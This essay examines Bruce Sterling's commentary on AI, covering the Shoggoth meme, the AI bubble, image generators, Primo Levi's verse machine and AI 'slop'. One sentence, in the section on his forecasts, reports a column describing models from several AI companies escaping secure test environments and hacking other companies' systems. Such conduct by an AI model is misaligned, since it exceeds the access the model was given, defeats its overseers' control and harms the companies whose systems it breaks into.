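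In Newsweek's *IT'S HERE!* (2023), Sterling describes the Basilisk as an AI from the future that can travel through time and kills anyone who gets in the way of building AI. The original thought experiment, from 2010, has no time travel. In it, a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and didn't help create it, and fear of this punishment could push them to help now. Few people accept the argument, but it is stranger than a *Terminator* plot and works differently. Sterling's version keeps the mood of the story but leaves out the reasoning that disturbed people.

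Sterling did better with the Shoggoth, one of the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that turn on their masters. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, describes a cartoon in which a mass of protoplasm with tentacles and eyestalks hides behind a human mask, and a feeler from the mask's mouth curls around a smiley face. The monster represents a language model just after its first training on enormous amounts of text. The mask and the smiley face represent the later training that turns it into a polite assistant.

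Sterling called the cartoon "a shrewd political comment." The raw model has all the power, he wrote, but even its programmers can't understand it, so the money is in making a cuter mask. He compared the result to a horseless carriage with a wooden horse's head on the front, a comforting disguise that designers call a skeuomorph. When the head comes off, people see a car, and later they stop noticing the car and see the highways, the traffic deaths and the polluted air.

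Brian Slesinsky, a programmer on the WELL, had already made part of this point in January. In Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2023*, he called ChatGPT's chat format a skeuomorphic design for people who wished they could talk to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. Sterling added the part about highways. He also described the mask as the web page and the prompt. That description is too shallow, because later training changes the model itself, so avoiding the website doesn't remove the mask.

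His claim that the builders can't understand the monster has also become a little less true. In the 2026 WELL discussion, Slesinsky pointed to research by the AI company Anthropic on "persona vectors," patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or evil. Researchers can strengthen the pattern for evil, which makes the model talk like a villain, or monitor such patterns for warning signs. They are still far from understanding the whole model, but it is not completely incomprehensible.

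Sterling's comparisons to the carriage and to carnival lead to different forecasts. Mardi Gras ends and the town goes back to what it was, but cars never went away, and the damage he listed came from their success. The summary under the essay's headline predicted both "disillusionment" and "new monsters of our own creation." The opposing view in 2023 was that the promise of language models was real and that AI was now on course to surpass people comprehensively.

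So far, Sterling's image of the carriage has fit events better than his image of Lent. He gave no date for Lent, so that prediction can't be called wrong, but language models have become much more capable since he wrote, and AI has settled famous problems in mathematics. The monsters have already appeared, while the disillusionment has not. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) describes recent revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

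Sterling's fellow cyberpunk Rudy Rucker affectionately wrote on Twitter that the essay made the "trademark cyberpunk move" of explaining an ultramodern development and then sneering at it. In the MetaFilter discussion *Folk stories are never facts* (2023), one reader thought the essay read as if ChatGPT had imitated a late-1990s Sterling article for *Wired*. Another defended it as a breezy introduction for people new to the subject.

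Two of their objections went deeper. Sterling had put AI's critics in the carnival parade too. He wrote that veteran researchers with misgivings had millions of eager listeners, and that indignant ethicists such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made entertaining reading. A reader posting as Artw replied that the ethicists had lost their jobs for talking about harms that AI companies were already causing. This was true of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had pushed out, but not of Bender, a university professor. Still, the carnival metaphor makes everyone look like a reveler and obscures the fact that some critics lost their jobs for speaking up. Another reader, RobotHero, noticed that the folk stories all feature an AI that is terrifyingly good at its job, and expected more immediate trouble from AI that did a job worse than a person but faster and more cheaply, because businesses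 would settle for it.

### From illusion to acid

In the 2023 WELL discussion, members were still experimenting with ChatGPT. Lebkowsky asked it about the state of the world and learned that its training had ended in 2021. He liked how plainly its answers showed that the conversation was an illusion. Plutopia News Network (2024) listed the themes of Sterling's "State of the World" interview as climate change, authoritarian regimes, the decline of social media, media distractions and scientific stagnation.

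AI came up throughout *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky*. On January 12, Sterling reported that professionals whose judgment he respected were raving about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Some were telling him, "I have godlike powers now." The mood reminded him of the acid tests, the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey threw in 1960s California. He wrote that he didn't believe the acid was godlike, but was "ready to believe that it's like acid."

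In 2004 Sterling had cited LSD as an example of a world-changing experience that faded. The comparison fits the programmers' feelings, which are poor evidence of how much they are getting done. It fits the programs less well, because software runs just as well for someone who has had no such experience. Slesinsky's report from the same morning was more down to earth. He compared his coding agent to a mechanic who announces a repair, hears that it failed and tries again. After a difficult session, they got a copying function to work on a tablet. A few days later he noticed a drawback. The agents kept coming back for more tasks, and anyone eager to keep them busy ended up working at their pace. That seems closer to the industrialized cognition Sterling had worried about in 2004 than to an LSD trip.

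On January 14, Sterling admitted in the Sterling and Lebkowsky discussion that he had long expected a world of shrinking populations but "didn't anticipate at all" its "tsunamis of people-like statistical-parrot entities." They could hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes. He called them "people-putty" for filling the cracks in a society where nobody was being born next door. The parrot image comes from a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, whose authors included the four ethicists he had named in *Newsweek*.

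He then took some of the admission back. The trend was so strange, he wrote, that it felt like "a collective hallucination," and people might wake up to find they had been living all along in Centralia, a Pennsylvania town above an underground fire that has burned for some sixty years. The town is mostly weeds turning into forest, rather than the dystopia one might expect. "Hallucination" is a fair word for the belief that a chatbot is somebody, but not for machine translation. The day before, Sterling had thanked another member for recommending a blog that he found "quite useful," largely because it seemed to be about machine translation of obscure Chinese texts.

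On January 16 he wrote that American science fiction, his own field, had not been about American science for a long time, because the urge to speculate had gone "straight into market speculation." He said companies now told visionary stories mainly to support stock bubbles. They promoted a Mars colony rather than satellites, and the metaverse, an immersive virtual world, rather than surveillance.

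This account of hype is sharper than the one about early sellers because it explains why companies tell grandiose stories about the future. Investors will pay more for a colony on Mars than for an internet service. But by Sterling's own account, a company can tell such a story and still have something to sell. Each of his examples involves a real business, and satellites and surveillance both work.

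Ed Finn made a similar point that October in the column that described the escaped models. Its subtitle was "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). Finn is not entirely independent of Sterling, since he founded the Arizona State University center that made Sterling its "visionary in residence" in 2013.

On January 17, in his discussion with Lebkowsky, Sterling defended his jaded tone. He wrote that it was an illusion to expect a technology to stay the way people had once liked it. Fax machines had helped bring down one tyranny in 1989, and people mistook an accident of that period for a general law about machines and freedom. Disillusionment didn't make him sad, because it was "something more like a vaccine." The comparison flatters him a little, since a vaccine protects against a particular disease, while someone who distrusts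 technological promises in general will doubt the true ones as much as the false. That distrust may be one reason talking machines surprised him.

Sterling still reads promises about AI. In November 2026, his profile on the newsletter platform Substack listed 54 publications that he followed or recommended, including a daily digest of AI news and *a16z Frontier*, whose name includes that of the venture capital firm a16z.

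### Is AI a bubble?

Many people now share Sterling's diagnosis. An author interviewed by Salon (2026) called AI the biggest tech bubble ever, because its promoters promise to replace human labor, and no earlier product could claim so large a market. The author considered greed and fraud lazy explanations for bubbles and looked for a material cause in how tech companies make money. In *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Ferguson (2026) wrote of an "Artificial Intelligence Mania" and asked whether it would end in the financial crisis that usually follows an investment boom. Ferguson also thought that no earlier invention had had the potential to replace humans altogether, which limits what we can learn from past manias.

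The financial worry has strong support. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. In November 2026 it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. Some AI financing is also circular. A chipmaker, for example, invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, so the same dollars appear as both investment in the AI company and demand for the chips. If either firm gets into trouble, it soon hurts the other.

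The technology could still work even if AI shares crashed. Share prices depend on expected profits, which depend on what rivals charge. If several companies sell equally good models, competition can push prices down until customers get most of the benefit and investors get very little. Shareholders lost heavily in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, but the trains kept running. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, but showing that the machines were a hallucination would require evidence that they could no longer do the work.

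A crash could still slow AI down, since companies that can't borrow build fewer data centers and train fewer large models. Lebkowsky suggested on the WELL that if demand fell short, some data centers might become shopping malls or amusement parks. Sterling's advice about the sense of wonder was not to "bet-the-farm when you're drunk on it." That is sensible advice for an investor, but less useful to people whose bank or pension fund has already invested their money in the boom.

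## What does he make of machine-made art and writing?

On November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sterling lectured on text-to-image generators in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. In a statement on the event's page, TU Eindhoven's *AI FOR ALL*, he called himself a "hardened skeptic" about artificial general intelligence but a big fan of neural networks and image generators. "Generally speaking, the stupider artificial intelligence is, the better I like it!" he added. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Sterling, 2020) had already described AI as a "grab-bag" of technologies, some of them ready for the artist's studio.

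### Checkerboards and broken glass

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written request, or prompt. According to *Creative Amplifiers* (2023), most generators of the time used a method called denoising diffusion. During training, a computer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate which part of each noisy picture is noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate a little at a time, using the prompt to steer each step toward pictures with similar captions. The program never draws an outline or looks up the rules for a checkerboard.

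Sterling illustrated this for his audience with pictures a generator had made from his simple instructions. Cursor's *Debating the dark side of AI*, a report from the university's news site, describes a checkerboard full of errors, a labyrinth with no way in, and a four-fingered hand in an impossible position. The generator "doesn't draw; it generates," he said. He called its pictures "automated statistics," which a program assembles from probabilities, pixel by pixel. "Pixel by pixel" is slightly off, since diffusion refines the whole picture at once, but the rest is fair. Someone drawing a checkerboard alternates the colors, and someone photographing one has a real board in front of the camera, but the generator worked only from the general look of checkerboards.

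Sterling blamed image generators' badly drawn hands on language, because people lack words for the many positions a hand can take. That was probably part of the reason, as few captions describe where the fingers go. But it can't be the whole reason, because later generators became much better at hands even though people still lacked those words.

His most disturbing picture showed a little boy happily eating glass shards for breakfast. The generator had followed the prompt exactly, without the common sense or scruples that would have stopped a person. Several speakers found his pictures gloomy. Lovink (2023) published the authorized transcript of the lecture as *Bruce Sterling on the Art of Text-to-Image Generative AI*.

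In *Robot in Roses*, Sterling (2017) had imagined nearly the opposite kind of machine artist, a robotic wheelchair called the Winkler, which an art critic follows over the Alps in 2187. The Winkler takes no orders, and in eight years of wandering it has made only thirty-one cataloged works, from materials such as pebbles, twigs and dry grass. The critic is sure that it is neither alive nor intelligent, yet he can't explain why its work is great art. Anyone could give orders to real image generators, and Oppenlaender (2023) wrote in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* that millions of people were using them. When Sterling posted the story online in January 2026, he said it was becoming "a cultural relic."

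### A poster for Filboid Studge

In a 2025 essay, Sterling tried to make a poster that had existed only in a short story, "Filboid Studge," written by the British satirist Saki in 1911. In the story, a poor artist makes a revolting breakfast cereal a success with a poster of the damned in Hell, tormented because they can't reach the cereal. Sterling noticed that Saki's description reads much like a prompt for the image generator Midjourney, and he listed the ways someone might use it.

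He began with "Option Zero," which was to leave Saki alone, because making the poster might insult a dead author and would "feed more hellish coal to the data centers owned by cruel billionaires." The next option was to hire an art historian, a poster artist and a printer, but he thought nobody would pay for that. So he used ChatGPT, through Microsoft's Bing. He pasted in Saki's paragraph, then asked for the style of Saki's illustrator, F. Carruthers Gould, then supplied a 1911 Grape-Nuts advertisement to imitate. He liked the faces in the Grape-Nuts version, though the lettering had spelling mistakes. Finally he asked for steampunk, a style that mixes Victorian dress with fantastic machinery, and told the program to give its imaginary artist an IQ of 140. He thought Saki would have found that picture "impressive and alarming."

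ChatGPT refused to caricature celebrities for Sterling, which Gould had done routinely, or to make an advertisement showing the rich and fashionable of 2025 in Hell. Less than three years earlier, in Eindhoven, he had shown a generator that would serve glass to a child. The rules that now blocked his satire were no substitute for common sense, since ChatGPT had been willing to show Edwardian celebrities suffering the same torment.

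Sterling asked, "What's the victory condition?" and left the question open. He compared the generated pictures to the plaster that archaeologists pour into the hollow left by a dog at Pompeii. The cast will never be the living dog, but it now exists. The comparison gives the generator a little too much credit, because the hollow preserves the shape of a real dog, whereas hundreds of different posters would fit Saki's paragraph equally well. Somebody has to choose among them, and that was most of Sterling's contribution.

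Wheaton College, in material about a talk by the writer and artist Vincent Warne, went further and said that image generators reveal that "all art is really curation." This claim leaves out the labor Sterling had accounted for in his second option, since a poster artist has to draw the poster as well as make choices about it.

Some of his other pictures were more casual. In August 2025 he had the same service update a cyberpunk figure from the magazine *Mondo 2000* with modern equipment and captioned the result "LLM slop." When he asked for a description, the chatbot listed the clothes and weapons and added that the trouser pockets probably held electromagnetic-pulse grenades.

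On January 9, 2026, Sterling used a generated picture to illustrate an argument. In the Sterling and Lebkowsky discussion, he and other members of the WELL were talking about a Chinese forum's predictions for 2049, which included flying cars. He called flying cars a byword for bad futurism and listed the usual objections, such as the cost and the danger of falling wrecks. Then he wondered whether China might build pilotless electric drones and call them flying cars, with a state-regulated platform dispatching them along fixed routes. He wrote that he could describe such a vehicle, but since it was 2026 he could "also just slop one up," and he linked to a picture. He still doubted that the vehicles made practical sense.

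### The merits of automated statistics

Sterling reused the phrase from Eindhoven in a talk on the artistic merits of automated statistics at Wheaton College in Massachusetts on October 23, 2024. The college's announcement quotes him calling AI "big tech oligarchy" in reply to people who see it as exciting start-up innovation. That was a judgment about who controls the technology, and he also called the technology itself great and "super interesting."

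Sterling preferred "automated statistics" to "artificial intelligence" because people expect so much of anything called intelligent that the machines look pathetic. He said it was amazing how much they could do when considered as automated statistics. His term is a useful correction to advertising, but it biases judgment the other way, since almost anything looks impressive to people who expect only statistics.

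Sterling wanted to know what kind of fiction chatbots write and what they would do to language and books. He said text generators "are no authors, they are no poets," yet their output has "the literary merits of something else." He had already written an essay on the peculiar English of chatbots, "Preliminary Notes on the Delvish Dialect," whose title plays on "delve," a word they were known for overusing. Treating their prose as a dialect lets a critic describe its features without first deciding whether it is good. It leaves open what the "something else" might be and whether anyone would want to read a book of it.

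Sterling also said nobody in AI had predicted image generators, which seemed as strange to him as a live trilobite. His own robot artist, the Winkler, was nothing like them either.

He expected the generators to vanish within twenty years into "the general mush of software," and he concluded that they were not a revolution. The forecast is plausible, because photo editors and word processors already include such features, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Electric motors disappeared into refrigerators, elevators and factory tools, and they still changed daily life enormously.

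### Primo Levi's poetry machine

Sterling found a better precedent for chatbots in Italian fiction. On March 12, 2025, as art director of Share Festival, a technology art festival in Turin, he told an SXSW audience about the festival's plan to rebuild the Versificatore, or Versifier, a machine that had never worked. Primo Levi invented it for a short play that appeared in a newspaper in 1960. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 4/1/25* (2025) reprinted long extracts from Sterling's talk, "How to Rebuild an Imaginary Future." Levi, a chemist from Turin, is best known for his account of surviving Auschwitz, but Turismo Torino's *La fantascienza di Primo Levi. Dal Versificatore a Chat GPT* (2025) counts more than half of his work as science fiction.

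In the play, an overworked poet considers buying an office machine that writes verse. According to Mindplex's *Writing in the 1960s, Primo Levi anticipated today's LLMs* (2025), the operator sets the subject, genre, meter and, optionally, the period. A red knob adjusts poetic license, which lets the machine bend words or coin new ones when nothing rhymes. The poet's secretary asks how a machine could have his taste and sensibility. During one sonnet, the machine gets stuck on rhymes for "air," and the poem turns into a rhymed request for a repair that includes a fuse's serial number. The poet buys the machine anyway and later teaches it to write prose. Pereira and de Paula (2022), in *Poesia, tecnologia e catástrofe*, read the play as an ironic and lucid treatment of the relation between poetry and humanity.

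Sterling called Levi's Versificatore a "prophetic vision" of large language models. The technical resemblance is loose, because the machine looks for suitable rhyme words in its dictionary and builds lines around them instead of predicting what comes next. Levi was much better at predicting how people would react, and Sterling praised him for that too. The characters in the 1971 television version respond with enthusiasm, commercial interest and dread, much as people did to ChatGPT.

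By October 2025, the festival had a cardboard prototype full of tubes, and Sterling interviewed it in front of an audience. In the comic dialogue, the Versificatore dismisses its modern rivals as "stochastic parrots" with no poetic soul. It says a true poet needs formal constraints and can't "spout and gush a billion words a day" like ChatGPT. It plans to become more Turinese than any human poet by writing in all the historical languages of Piedmont, the region around Turin.

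On December 7, Sterling spoke at MUFANT, Turin's museum of science fiction, which was to display the machine. The original was a plywood and glass prop. Multiplayer, an American design company, had made an accurate 3D model from the television program to make further copies easier to build. Sterling had spoken in March of an AI "that works in public and speaks Italian poetry," but in December he said the machine needed a scriptwriter, which suggests that people would still write at least some of its lines.

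He drew a lesson from the project that was more about preservation than poetry. He compared the Versificatore to a magic lantern, an early slide projector. The lantern is obsolete and nobody can save it, he said, but people can work to save the magic. In 2004, at the end of his Dead Media Project, a collection of notes on extinct forms of communication, he had similarly concluded that media die when the technology underneath them collapses. Google's translation software read out the Italian version of his museum speech, and for the last joke he had it ask how long it would live if typewriters and televisions die.

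Sterling also wrote a sequel to Levi's play. Sixty years later, the poet produces clickbait, promotes a new cryptocurrency, and wants to know why he is "reduced to prompt engineering." His secretary expects a cartoon robot to take her job. In Levi's play the poet bought a machine to get through his routine work, but in the sequel he has the machine and only routine work left to do.

### Who makes slop?

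Slop is mass-produced, low-quality AI output. At Eindhoven in 2022, before the word was common, the design researcher Kristina Andersen had already proposed a filter for "AI-generated junk" or a compulsory label, according to Cursor. In *State of the World 2025* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2025), Sterling wrote on January 3 that slop was a business practice and "is not inherent in AI as a technology." One of his counterexamples was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who won his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Another was machine translation, which Sterling reads a great deal of. It sometimes makes things up, but in his experience it never reduces a text to slop. He thought the worst slop was meant to attract webcrawlers, the programs that index the web, and not to be read by people.

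His counterexamples can be checked against something, though he didn't mention this. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape, and a translation can be compared with its original. An article generated to fill a web page has nothing to be checked against. Business provides the reason to produce these articles by the million, but the technology also contributes to the problem, because it produces fluent text just as readily when there is nothing to get right.

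A year later, Sterling was using "slop" more loosely. On January 16, 2026, in the Sterling and Lebkowsky discussion, he marveled at how saturated language models were in science fiction. He wrote that if someone asked for a parody of Bruce Sterling, they could "slop-out quite a good one," and added, "Of course it's slop." Here the word covers a parody that is good and that a reader might request for fun rather than for business.

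He also said that companies could now ship an AI product in ten days, so designers had to concentrate on getting people to like slop and "not panic at the very sight of it." He called this "the varnish on barbarism." His *Newsweek* essay had made much the same complaint about putting a cuter mask on the monster.

Jon Lebkowsky answered that morning. He thought the word "slop" partly expressed anxiety about a new technology few people understand, though he granted that people had reason to worry about floods of generated content and the loss of human authorship. He argued that slop is a product of "uncurated scale," which people had achieved without AI, only more slowly. He added that careful people could make valuable AI-assisted work by prompting, editing and selecting. He was more afraid of what an authoritarian government might do with AI that tracks its enemies.

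Sterling and Lebkowsky mostly agree on the cause of slop. Neither blames the technology itself, and the business practice Sterling describes explains why the mass output Lebkowsky describes goes uncurated. Suppose a web page costs a tenth of a cent to generate and earns two tenths of a cent from advertising. A million pages make a profit of $1,000. Paying an editor $15 an hour to spend one minute on each page would cost $250,000, so the business is profitable only if it publishes the pages without checking them. A hobbyist who floods a forum with generated stories, without reading them or earning any money, is producing slop by Lebkowsky's test but not by Sterling's original one.

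Sterling and Lebkowsky disagree more about whether a single piece of work can be slop. By Lebkowsky's standard, Sterling's picture of a flying car probably isn't slop, because Sterling wanted one picture to go with one argument and had worked out what the vehicle was for before he asked a machine to show it.
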